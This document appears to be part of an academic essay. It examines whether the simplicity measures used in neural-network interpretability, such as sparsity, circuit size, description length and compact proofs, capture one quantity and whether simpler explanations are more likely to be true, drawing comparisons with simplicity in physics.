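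One still has to decide which quantities the definitions should lead back to. Everyone can agree on what the inputs and outputs are, but they can't tie a description to the mechanism, because two networks can compute the same function by different methods. Individual weights and neurons are closer to the mechanism, but their numbering and scale are arbitrary, so a good measure of length should not depend on either. The rank of a weight matrix meets this condition, but the number of bits needed to store the weights to a fixed precision may not.

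A third possibility is to use the operations one can carry out on the network. In parameter decomposition, any selection of pieces gives weights that run in the original architecture, so one can test a claim about a piece directly by ablating it. Compact proofs come closest to Scorzato's requirement, because a proof starts from the actual weights and ends with a guarantee about performance, and its length includes every calculation in between. But a proof needs a formal definition of good performance and a specified range of inputs. Both are easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers and much harder for honesty or sound reasoning.

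Even if researchers agreed on such a starting point, small differences in length would mean little. The twofold difference between the last two proofs in the table could easily disappear if a multiplication counted as more work than an addition. But checking every input in the four-number task takes about four million times as many operations as the proof that separates the network's parts, and no reasonable way of counting operations would reverse that ranking.

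## Whether these criteria measure one thing

Sparsity, minimality and compactness all favour small explanations, but they may favour different ones. If they are rough estimates of a single quantity, better measures should remove the disagreements. But if they are different quantities, calling an explanation "simple" means little unless we specify in what respect.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

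Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework lists properties for choosing between explanations of a neural network. It combines four accounts of explanation. The Bayesian account contributes accuracy (the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true) and several measures of how much an explanation predicts. Kuhn's list contributes consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch contributes the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that small changes make it worse. On the fourth account, from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, an explanation is better if it appeals to general laws.

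The framework measures simplicity in three ways. Parsimony is the number of entities, conciseness is the number of bits needed to state an explanation E to someone who already knows the background theory, and complexity, written k(E), is the length of the shortest program that generates E. Lower values are better on all three. Ayonrinde and Jaburi trust parsimony least, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity and a count gives an elaborate entity the same weight as a trivial one. Their scoring guide gives full marks for simplicity only to methods that use conciseness or complexity. They class L0 as a form of parsimony and give circuit methods partial marks.

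They regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question. The gap affects other parts of the framework too. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k can be any measure of complexity. Until someone chooses k, nobody can calculate how hard an explanation is to vary.

Philosophers' lists of criteria are no more uniform. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) compares 16 works, eight of which include simplicity or parsimony. In the common definition it gives, the simpler of two theories explains the same facts with fewer theoretical requirements. A separate virtue, modesty, favours the logically weaker theory, the one that its rival implies. A theory that keeps only some of its rival's assumptions is both simpler and more modest, but a theory with fewer and different assumptions is only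 simpler. Circuits can differ in the same way. In the toy network with six parts, v₁ is smaller than the circuit made of v₂ and v₄ but is not contained in it.

### One example, ten counts

Leask and colleagues describe a small example in which every input is a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. One dictionary has six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them on each input. Another has nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and uses one on each input. Both can reconstruct every activation exactly.

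The table assumes that the nine combinations are equally common and that the six separate directions are perpendicular. It also assumes that a layer has 768 activations, as in GPT-2, and that each number in the dictionary takes 8 bits.

| What is counted | Six separate features | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of feature strengths (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
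| Entropy of the features' contributions | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Features in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Features needed to name the colour | 3 | 9 |
| Features needed to recognise a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Bits per input, with colour and shape coded separately | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Bits per input, with any pair of the six allowed | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| Bits per input, with every feature coded on its own | 5.51 | 4.53 |
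| Bits to write down the dictionary | 36,864 | 55,296 |

The entropy in the third row comes from research on a different kind of explanation, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats such an explanation as simplest when one feature has the whole score. Two equal contributions give an entropy of 1 bit. If one feature contributed 95 per cent and the other 5, the entropy would be about 0.29 bits, but L0 would be 2 in both cases.

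The fifth and sixth rows count the parts needed for one behaviour, as circuit research does, and the ranking depends on the behaviour. To name the colour, the six-feature dictionary needs only its three colour features, while the nine-feature dictionary needs all of its features because each colour appears in three combinations. But the nine-feature dictionary needs only one feature to recognise a blue square.

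Picking one of nine combinations takes log₂9 = 3.17 bits. The six-feature dictionary needs the same number if the code has one slot for the colour and another for the shape, because 2 × log₂3 is also 3.17. If the code allows any two of the six features, there are 15 pairs and each message takes log₂15 = 3.91 bits. The extra 0.74 bits come from allowing pairs that never occur, such as "red and green". When Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse splitting, they code each feature independently. This wastes even more bits because the code also allows inputs with no colour.

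We also have to write down the dictionary. Each direction takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, so the three additional features add 18,432 bits. If the code allows any pair, the nine-feature dictionary saves 0.74 bits per input and becomes the shorter choice after about 25,000 inputs. If colour and shape have their own slots, the nine-feature dictionary saves nothing per input, so the six-feature dictionary is shorter for any number of inputs. There are ten ways to divide six features into two groups of three, so specifying the slots takes about 3.3 bits, sent once. The slots save more than that within five inputs.

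The two dictionaries differ less in complexity than in conciseness. Each of the nine directions is a scaled sum of one colour direction and one shape direction, so a program can store the six directions and build the nine from them with a short loop. The program for the larger dictionary is therefore longer by the length of that loop, not by 18,432 bits.

With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the dictionary of separate features would have 200 features and the dictionary of combinations would have 10,000, but L0 would still be 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The counts would not conflict if colour and shape always went together. If everything red were a circle, everything green a square and everything blue a triangle, three combination features would be enough, and they would do at least as well as the six separate ones on every count. These counts disagree because colour and shape vary independently,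 which is also when a person would most naturally describe them separately.

### Which physics conception matches which criterion?

The next table sets each criterion from interpretability beside the closest conception of simplicity in physics.

| Criterion | What it counts | Over what | In what language | Closest conception in physics | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | Available features | One layer, all inputs | Learned directions | Kinds of entity | Researchers choose the number, whereas a symmetry group fixes the number of force carriers |
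| L0 | Active features | One input | Learned directions | None that is clear | Physicists don't call a theory simpler because fewer particles take part in an event |
| Circuit size | Heads, neurons or connections | One behaviour | The network's own parts | Number of assumptions | A circuit is a selection from a complete list of parts, which physicists don't have |
| Rank of a component | Independent directions | One component | The weights | Degrees of freedom | Physicists count these for a whole system, and a rank-one component can still do several jobs |
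| Description length | Bits | A set of inputs | A stated code | Brevity of the equations | Physicists have no agreed code for equations |
| Unexplained parameters in a compact proof | Numbers that the explanation leaves open | The whole network | A formal proof | Free parameters | Physicists have to measure theirs, while every weight in a network is known |
| None | General laws | All networks | None agreed | Few principles | Interpretability has hardly any such laws to count |

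The best match is between dictionary size and the number of kinds of particle. Each is the length of a list of what a theory has available, and Branahl would put both lists in an ontology of information. L0 is more like the number of animals that damaged one lawn, because it counts the things an explanation uses for a single event. Keeping that count small is reasonable when explaining one event to a person. But a theory in particle physics has to cover every event, and a collision that produces hundreds of particles doesn't make the theory more complicated.

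L0 can miss complexity because an explanation with only one active feature may depend on a very large dictionary. Branahl finds a similar tradeoff in string theory. It has one kind of fundamental entity and one principle, but he counts its 11 or 26 dimensions and about 10⁵⁰⁰ parallel universes against it.

In particle physics, simplicity now mainly means having few principles. This conception has almost no counterpart in interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count it as simplicity. Their framework has a separate virtue, unification, which is how much better an explanation predicts observations together than one at a time. They find circuit research weak on unification, because researchers usually study each circuit alone and have no general laws about which circuits to expect. The pair of attention heads that completes "Harry" with "Potter" is a partial exception, since models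 use such heads for many tasks.

### Several measures behind one word

The first of the four conditions for inheriting physics' problem, that one word covers several measures, holds in both fields. Mättig and Stöltzner attribute physicists' long-standing worries about the Standard Model's many parameters to a wish for simplicity. *Effective Field Theories and the Role of Consistency in Theory Choice* (2012) applies the criteria of Burton Richter, who shared the 1976 Nobel Prize in Physics, and concludes that the Standard Model wins on simplicity with "no contest". Hawking had called it ugly for its 24 numbers. These verdicts are compatible because the paper compares the Standard Model with its existing rivals, while Hawking's complaint compares it with a theory that nobody has found.

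Some definitions in AI research treat complexity as a single score. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a model that closely approximates a black box on some region of inputs and whose complexity Ω is no higher than a threshold. It leaves Ω unspecified to keep the definition general, so which models count as explanations depends on the choice of Ω. In the example with colours and shapes, only the nine-feature dictionary qualifies if Ω is L0 and the threshold is 1, while only the other dictionary qualifies if Ω is dictionary size and the threshold is 6.

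Bushnaq and colleagues are more careful and define "minimal" and "simple" separately, with a loss for each. But their count of active components depends on which of their two reasonable definitions of "active" is used. A component can be active because the output would change without it, or because the incoming activations point strongly in its direction. The second definition generally gives more active components, since superposition produces many interactions that don't affect the output.

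The second condition, that the measures rank rivals differently, holds in the colour example by design. It also holds for at least some real networks, as with the two compact proofs, one of which leaves fewer parameters unexplained but takes more operations. In other cases the measures agree, as when OpenAI's sparse weights also led to sparser activations. A conflict is most likely when an explanation can lower one count by raising another, which is always possible if the method can enlarge its dictionary without penalty.

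### Drift or correction?

The third condition is that the preferred measure changes over time. Since 2023, work on features and weight components has produced this sequence:

- 2023: an L1 penalty on the strengths of features
- 2024: direct control of the number of active features, with TopK or with JumpReLU's thresholds
- October 2024: description length
- January 2025: few active components of the weights, each with low rank
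- later in 2025: few active components, each with a rank of exactly one
- April 2026: separate losses for minimality, simplicity and mechanistic faithfulness.

Most of these steps fixed a fault. The L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are, and L0 rewards splitting features needlessly. Rank-one components sometimes had two unrelated functions, and random ablation missed failures that an adversary could find. In McAllister's account, physicists come to prefer the kinds of theory that have succeeded, whereas here the measure of simplicity changed mainly after failures.

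Not every step fits that description. The researchers who fixed the rank at one did so largely to save memory, because a component covering all the weights takes up as much space as the model itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends JumpReLU for a reason other than the fault in L1, namely that its features behave almost like on–off switches, which is closer to "the theoretical ideal of discrete semantic features". That is an expectation about what features should be like, and it is more like the ideals that Branahl criticises than like a repair.

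The sequence also looks less like steady progress if it starts earlier. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) already controlled the number of active units exactly, as TopK does. On images of handwritten digits, it found that allowing only ten active units gave features that were "too global" and did not divide the image into parts. Eleven years later, Ayonrinde and colleagues found the same fault on the same dataset and used it to argue for description length. The 2013 paper aimed to learn features for tasks such as image classification, so interpretability researchers may have had reasons to begin with L1. But custom probably played a part. John von Neumann, whom Branahl quotes, wrote in 1955 that simplicity is largely a matter of historical background, previous conditioning and "customary procedures".

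Some of the repairs also relied on people to judge that two jobs were unrelated, or that pen strokes are better features than whole digits. These judgements may well be right, but they make the measure of simplicity depend on what people find natural.

L0, however, has remained in use through all the changes of formula. Bushnaq and colleagues still name it as one of the two most important measures of a decomposition, alongside resistance to adversarial ablation. Their minimality loss approximates L0 by adding up gᵖ, where g is a piece's importance between 0 and 1. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4 because high values of p are easier to optimise. At the start, two pieces with importance ½ have a total loss of 0.5 and one piece with importance 1 has a loss of 1, so the loss favours the two pieces. By the end, the two pieces have a total loss of 1.52 and the single piece still has a loss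 of 1, so the ranking has reversed even though the researchers' aim has not changed.

The meaning of "minimal" has changed more than the mathematics has. In the 2022 study of how GPT-2 chooses a name, a minimal circuit had no parts that were unnecessary for the behaviour as a whole. In Bushnaq and colleagues' method, a minimal decomposition uses as few components as possible on each input, which people who train autoencoders call sparsity. A reader who applies results about one kind of minimality to the other would make the mistake Branahl warns about. Apart from this change in meaning, the third condition holds only weakly. Physicists moved from seeking few particles to seeking few principles. The equivalent in interpretability would be for researchers to give up on L0 and count general laws instead, which they haven't done.

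### The case for a single target

These measures may disagree because of what each one leaves out. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that sparsity is a special case of description length. Their formula supports this when the dictionary is fixed, since its upper limit on the bits per input is then proportional to L0, and the limit and L0 rank explanations in the same order.

A similar argument works for circuits. Specifying which k of GPT-2 small's edges belong to a circuit takes more bits as k grows, until k reaches half the total number of edges. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit takes about 42 bits to specify, and their 1,158-edge circuit takes about 7,200. When circuits are chosen from the same list of parts, the smaller one has the shorter description.

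Description length can also settle the colour example. L0 doesn't count the dictionary and dictionary size doesn't count the inputs, but the full message includes both. With the best code, the six-feature dictionary gives the shortest message. On this view, each criterion measures part of the description length, and the criteria conflict only because each leaves something out.

Gauderis and colleagues develop this position most fully. They divide the length of an explanation into a representation cost and an interpretation cost. The representation cost covers each component of the model and the connections between components. Splitting a complicated component into simpler ones makes the components shorter to describe but adds connections, so there is a best level of detail. The interpretation cost is the difficulty of relating the components to concepts people have. They treat sparsity and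 low rank as convenient substitutes for the quantity researchers want to reduce.

The sum of the two costs is provably at least as large as the length of the shortest possible description of the explanation. Reducing the sum is therefore a sensible strategy, but it doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation, because the sum can fall from 100 bits to 80 while the length of the shortest description rises from 50 to 60.

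A more serious difficulty is that researchers can calculate only the representation cost. Gauderis and colleagues concede that the other cost, which depends on the reader, has no universal measure. J. B. S. Haldane made a similar point in a 1927 example that Branahl retells, comparing how simple a wave equation and the phrase "it oozes" seem to physicists and to lawyers. A more compact representation may also be harder to interpret, for instance if it replaces components that match human concepts directly with ones that match them only through a complicated formula.

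Gauderis and colleagues show that compression is certain to help if the code gives shorter lengths to models that people find easier to interpret. They suggest building such a code from properties like sparsity, low dimension or hierarchy. This condition is useful because it states exactly what researchers have been assuming. But it can't be evidence that the criteria measure one thing, because it assumes that compactness and ease of interpretation agree. A code that favours sparsity can also conflict with one that favours hierarchy, as happened with the features for animals and birds.

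Researchers would still have to agree on whether to describe a network's activations, the weights it uses or its computation, which is what Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want to describe. Each has its own simplest description, and nobody has shown that the three descriptions lead to the same explanation.

I think the single-target view is right that the criteria are related and that many of their conflicts come from missing terms, but researchers still have to choose a code. Given 30,000 coloured shapes, a researcher whose code allows any pair of features would choose the nine-feature dictionary, while one whose code has slots for colour and shape would choose the six-feature one. They could compare codes and use whichever gives the shortest message overall. This is easy with six features, which divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, but a real dictionary may have 25,000 features,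 and nobody knows which groupings to look for.

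## Whether a simple explanation is more likely to be true

A researcher who has chosen a code can tell which of two explanations is shorter, but still has to decide what advantage the shorter one has. It might be more likely to be true, it might predict the network's behaviour better on new inputs, or it might only be easier for people to use. Probability theory is relevant to the first two possibilities, and experiments on people are relevant to the third.

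### The Occam factor

By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two theories after a measurement equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. This factor is the probability of the data under one theory divided by their probability under the other. If a theory has a free parameter θ, the probability of the data D is an average over the values that θ might have:

P(D | theory) = Σ P(D | θ) P(θ).

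P(θ) is the prior, the probability given to each value of θ before the measurement. A parameter that could have taken many values spreads the probability over many possible results, so each result gets little of it.

Suppose that one theory sets a quantity at exactly 0, while a more flexible theory allows any whole number from −10 to 10 and makes all 21 equally probable in advance. An instrument shows the true value half the time, one too many a quarter of the time and one too few a quarter of the time. It shows 1. Under the simple theory this result has a probability of ¼. The best value in the flexible theory, 1, gives it a probability of ½, so the flexible theory fits twice as well. But the average over all 21 values is only

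(½ + ¼ + ¼) / 21 = 1/21,

and the Bayes factor is ¼ ÷ 1/21 = 5.25 in favour of the simple theory. Dividing the flexible theory's average by its best fit gives 2/21, which statisticians call its Occam factor. It is the price of flexibility, and here it outweighs the better fit.

The penalty for flexibility depends on the prior, even when the data and the number of free parameters stay the same. If the flexible theory allows values from −100 to 100, the Bayes factor in favor of the simple theory rises to about 50. If it allows only −1, 0 and 1, the factor is exactly 1, which favors neither theory. If it allows only 0 and 1, the factor favors the flexible theory by 3 to 2.

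Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, finds the same dependence in Jeffreys's example of a ball falling under gravity. One law has terms in time and time squared, and its rival adds a term in time cubed. Four measurements favour the first law by about 120 to 1. The third measurement contributes a factor of 18, because two measurements roughly fix the first law's two parameters but leave the rival's prediction vague. Fowlie's prior allowed the extra coefficient to be around 50 metres per second cubed, positive or negative. That range might suit a fluttering sheet of paper, but if the extra term stood for a slow change in the strength of gravity, the change would have to be tiny. A much narrower prior would then be appropriate, and the data would favour neither law.

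Wrinch and Jeffreys assumed that simple laws have a higher prior probability. The Occam factor needs no such assumption, but it penalises flexibility rather than the number of parts. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, call low flexibility parsimony by constraints and having few parts parsimony by components. Their example of a theory with only parsimony by constraints is quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, which has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. L0 and circuit size count components, so the Occam factor doesn't directly support them.

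Fowlie uses the calculation to defend naturalness against Hossenfelder's objection that nobody has a probability distribution over the parameters of a theory. He says the probabilities describe what physicists don't know and don't require a random process that picked the parameters. He compares two theories of the Z boson's mass. In the first, the mass is a free parameter. In the second, the square of the mass is the small difference between a free parameter and a huge correction, set by an energy of 10¹⁸ GeV. If physicists are equally ignorant of the parameter's scale in both theories, the Bayes factor is about 10³² against the second.

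A prior concentrated on values that almost cancel the correction would remove this penalty. Fowlie points out that such a prior would have to be extraordinarily narrow, but it results from treating the difference between the value and the correction as the basic quantity. The ambiguity in the fine-tuning measure Δ therefore reappears in the choice of prior. He also accepts that someone could initially consider the theory without the correction 10³² times less plausible, for instance because it needs an additional symmetry.

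Ranking explanations by description length amounts to giving an explanation of L bits a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so the code sets the prior and each extra bit halves the probability. In the example with coloured shapes, the six-feature dictionary needs 0.74 more bits per input than the nine-feature one if the code allows any pair of features, but the two need the same number if the code has slots for colour and shape. Over 100 inputs, the choice of code changes the odds between the dictionaries by a factor of 2⁷⁴, or about 10²². Someone who treats a short description as evidence of truth needs a reason to trust the code that strongly.

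### Simplicity and prediction

A standard result in statistical learning theory does connect simplicity with prediction, but the simplicity belongs to the whole set of candidates. Suppose a researcher fixes N candidate models in advance and tests them on m randomly chosen examples. With 95 per cent confidence, every candidate's error rate on new examples of the same kind will differ from its measured error rate by at most

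√(ln(40N) / 2m).

Only the number of candidate models matters for the guarantee, so a small set of very complicated models gets the same guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. For infinite sets, the theory replaces the number of candidates with the set's capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary data. Capacity need not follow the number of parameters, since the curves y = sin(αx) have a single parameter but infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model, and that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the model.

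The formula can be applied to circuits in GPT-2, where there are about 5.7 trillion ways to choose three of the 32,500 edges. If a researcher decides in advance to consider only circuits of that size and tests them on 10,000 sentences, the circuits' error rates on new sentences will be within about 4 percentage points of the measured ones. For circuits with 1,158 edges the margin is 50 points, which makes the guarantee useless. A three-edge circuit that chooses the right name in every test is therefore more reliably accurate on new sentences than a 1,158-edge circuit that does the same. Yet three edges are too few for the mechanism that Wang and colleagues describe. In this case, small size supports a prediction about the outputs but not a claim about how GPT-2 produces them. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) defends trading fit for simplicity but acknowledges the same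 limits. Its argument concerns only predictive accuracy and assumes that new data come from the same source as the old.

Complex models often predict better than simple ones. According to Dubova and colleagues, a simplifying assumption helps when it is roughly right. If most untested drugs do nothing, it helps to assume that a new one does nothing until the data show otherwise. Making the same assumption about aspirin's side effects would probably make predictions worse, because aspirin is known to affect the body. They also point out that models using a few important variables predict whether offenders will reoffend about as well as complex models do, while very complex models have succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins.

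Adding parameters can first harm prediction and then improve it, a pattern known as double descent. Dubova and colleagues illustrate it with curves fitted to noisy points from a cubic equation. A straight line predicts badly because it is too rigid, and a polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly because it follows the noise. Polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well. Large neural networks behave similarly. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, networks that classified images well could also learn randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. The networks therefore predicted well even though their capacity was far too large for the classical guarantee to apply.

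Some researchers have tried to explain this with a new version of Occam's razor. Many functions fit the training data perfectly, and they propose that training picks the smoothest of these, or the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training must favour some functions over others, but they object to calling the favoured ones "simple". They argue that the word suggests support from a theorem about sets of models, when nobody has shown why those particular functions should predict well. Others question the pattern itself. A 2023 analysis by Curth and colleagues found that the second descent disappears for several older methods when parameters are counted by how much they affect the fit, but the analysis did not cover deep networks.

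Even if training favours simple functions, the resulting networks may not have simple mechanisms. A function is a relation between inputs and outputs, and a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way.

### Do simple explanations help people?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people on whether simpler models are easier to use. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that had either two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so little except the presentation varied.

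In the first experiment, with about 250 people in each group, those who saw the formula with two inputs were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. Both models priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

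Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, the difference nearly vanished when a note pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. So having few inputs made the model easier to predict but didn't make its mistakes easier to notice. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) likewise found no sign that the number of features in an explanation affected how well people could pick the more accurate of two models. These results show that a shorter explanation can help with one task and make no difference to another, but they may not hold for specialists studying a circuit, because the participants were members of the public looking at small models.

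People's preferences about explanations don't match the counts that interpretability researchers use. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) asked people to diagnose aliens with invented diseases. In one version, two diseases together caused the symptoms, and a third disease could cause both of them. Participants could say that the alien had all three diseases or that it had developed the two independently. The first explanation has more causes but leaves only one unexplained, and 83 per cent chose it. In the other version, a single disease caused the symptoms and might or might not have resulted from an earlier one. Both explanations then have one unexplained cause, and 44 per cent chose the longer one. Only 36 people passed the reading checks in this experiment, but a second experiment with 291 people showed the same pattern.

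These participants seem to have minimised the number of unexplained causes, whereas L0 and circuit size count every part. The participants' preference is closer to the physicists' wish for few principles. A circuit that traces a behaviour back to one early component might satisfy a reader more than a smaller circuit that starts from several.

The second experiment also showed how far the preference can override evidence. Before making their diagnosis, participants saw which diseases 120 aliens had. Their choices still fitted a prior probability of 0.69 for the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, on top of any support from the frequencies.

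Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, traced one source of this bias in three studies with 982 people. In one scenario, an old clock runs slow and skips hours. Fault A causes both problems, while fault B causes one and fault C the other. The participants learned that each fault, independently of the others, was present in 80 per cent of such clocks. They then compared two complete explanations:

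- A without B or C has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2 per cent.
- B and C without A has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8 per cent.

The second explanation is four times as probable, but on average people rated the first as more likely. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people attend to the causes an explanation includes and neglect those it rules out. The bias shrank when the scenario made the absent causes matter. A claim about a circuit also includes some causes and rules out others, since it means that some parts of the network produce a behaviour and all the others don't. A reader who neglects the parts ruled out will find a small circuit more convincing than they should.

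People do not always prefer simple explanations. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference for simplicity was strong for one arrangement of causes, modest for another and reversed for a third. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* that people's preferences match the Bayesian penalty for flexibility, but persist even when they lead to worse decisions. The intuition that an explanation is right because it is simple may reflect a sensible general habit and still be unreliable for neural networks.

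### What researchers can check in a network

Physicists rely on simplicity partly because they lack data. Interpretability researchers don't have that shortage, since they know every weight and can calculate every activation, but they still have to choose between explanations that fit the data. Méloux and colleagues had full access to a network with six hidden neurons and found more than 45,000 explanations that fitted it.

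The freedom to intervene on a network weakens the analogy with physics more. Nobody can change the strength of a force to see what happens to protons, and testing the lifetime of the proton took thousands of tonnes of water and years of waiting. A researcher can set an activation to any value and see the result almost at once. In the network with two redundant pathways, changing one part at a time showed that both of the smallest circuits were incomplete. But the result of an intervention can depend on what replaces the activation, and a large network allows more combinations of interventions than anyone could try.

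Physicists also cannot build a universe with laws of their choosing and check whether its simplest theory is true. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by planting a known mechanism in a test network, as Olah did with absolute values, or by generating activations from known features. Enough of these tests could show how often each measure of simplicity favors the true explanation. Suppose that two explanations reproduce a network's outputs equally well, and that the simpler one is the planted mechanism in 80 of 100 test networks. For another network of the same kind, this would justify odds of four to one that the simpler explanation is true. If the simpler explanation were right in only 50 of the 100, simplicity would not be evidence for it.

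The tests so far don't provide such a rate, because researchers designed several to expose a particular fault. Olah repeated one input until a false feature appeared, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately set L0 too low. The results also depend on how closely a test resembles a real network. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all the planted features when these were equally common, but fewer than half when some were much rarer. A good record on artificial cases would therefore be evidence about a language model only to the extent that the cases resemble it.

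These checks determine whether the fourth condition holds, which is that researchers take simplicity as a sign of truth without testing it independently. It holds for researchers who choose the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0 and then treat its features as the model's own, because reconstruction error and L0 can both favour the wrong features. But Wang and colleagues tested their account of GPT-2 on sentences designed to make the proposed mechanism fail, and Bushnaq and colleagues searched for ablations that would break their decomposition. The condition therefore describes a common practice, but not the whole field.

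The remaining difference from physics is that people may want an explanation of a network for a practical purpose, such as finding the cause of an error. This is a good reason to keep the explanation short, whether or not the network is simple. But the analogy with physics applies again when someone presents the shortened explanation as the network's mechanism.

### Can a large network have a short explanation?

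Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that large networks have short, true explanations. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could easily grasp might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. If such an explanation existed, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued similarly that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians in images, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

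They also argue that compression loses rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones, and that the field's record supports their doubts. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

However, the size of a network is weak evidence about the length of its shortest explanation. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained have many parameters, but they can be described briefly as attending to the largest number and copying it. Dubova and colleagues cite work in which researchers compressed a complex trained model into a simpler one that was equally accurate, although simple models trained directly on the data did worse. Learning a task may therefore require a large model even if a smaller one can store what was learned. A language model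 also stores too many facts to list in a paragraph, but an explanation could describe how the model looks one up.

A paragraph is also too strict a limit for an explanation. Engineers can work with long manuals because they need only a few pages at a time. Similarly, in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, only about 2 per cent of the pieces in use are active at any position in a text. The model does predict text noticeably worse with only the active pieces in place. That loss partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's general doubt, but it can be measured, and better methods might reduce it.

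Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. A model can fail disastrously on one input in a thousand even if its error rate is guaranteed to within 4 percentage points. Compact proofs do have to allow for every case, but they tend to guarantee less as they get shorter. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, the guaranteed accuracy fell sharply as the proofs relied on more of the explanation. If a short explanation guarantees so little about such an easy task, a short explanation of a large language model probably guarantees even less.

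Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead study patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with traits such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns. This approach doesn't require explaining the mechanism. But one pattern for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit, and it could miss rare cases for the same reason.

They suggest that mechanistic interpretability attracts people who like neatness, and that clinging to this preference means wanting deep learning systems "to be something different from what they are". Branahl criticizes idealized simplicity in much the same way. Like the Standard Model, a network's full list of weights fits, has no simpler rival that fits as well, and disappoints people who hoped for something tidier. But physicists can understand and use the Standard Model as it is, whereas nobody can learn how a large network works by reading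 its weights. Interpretability researchers therefore have a practical reason, which Hawking lacked, for wanting a shorter account.

That reason justifies writing a summary and measuring what it leaves out, but not assuming that the network consists of a few clean parts. The GPT-2 autoencoder leaves 7 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. A researcher who dismisses this remainder as noise only because it doesn't fit the dictionary makes the assumption that Branahl criticises in physics.
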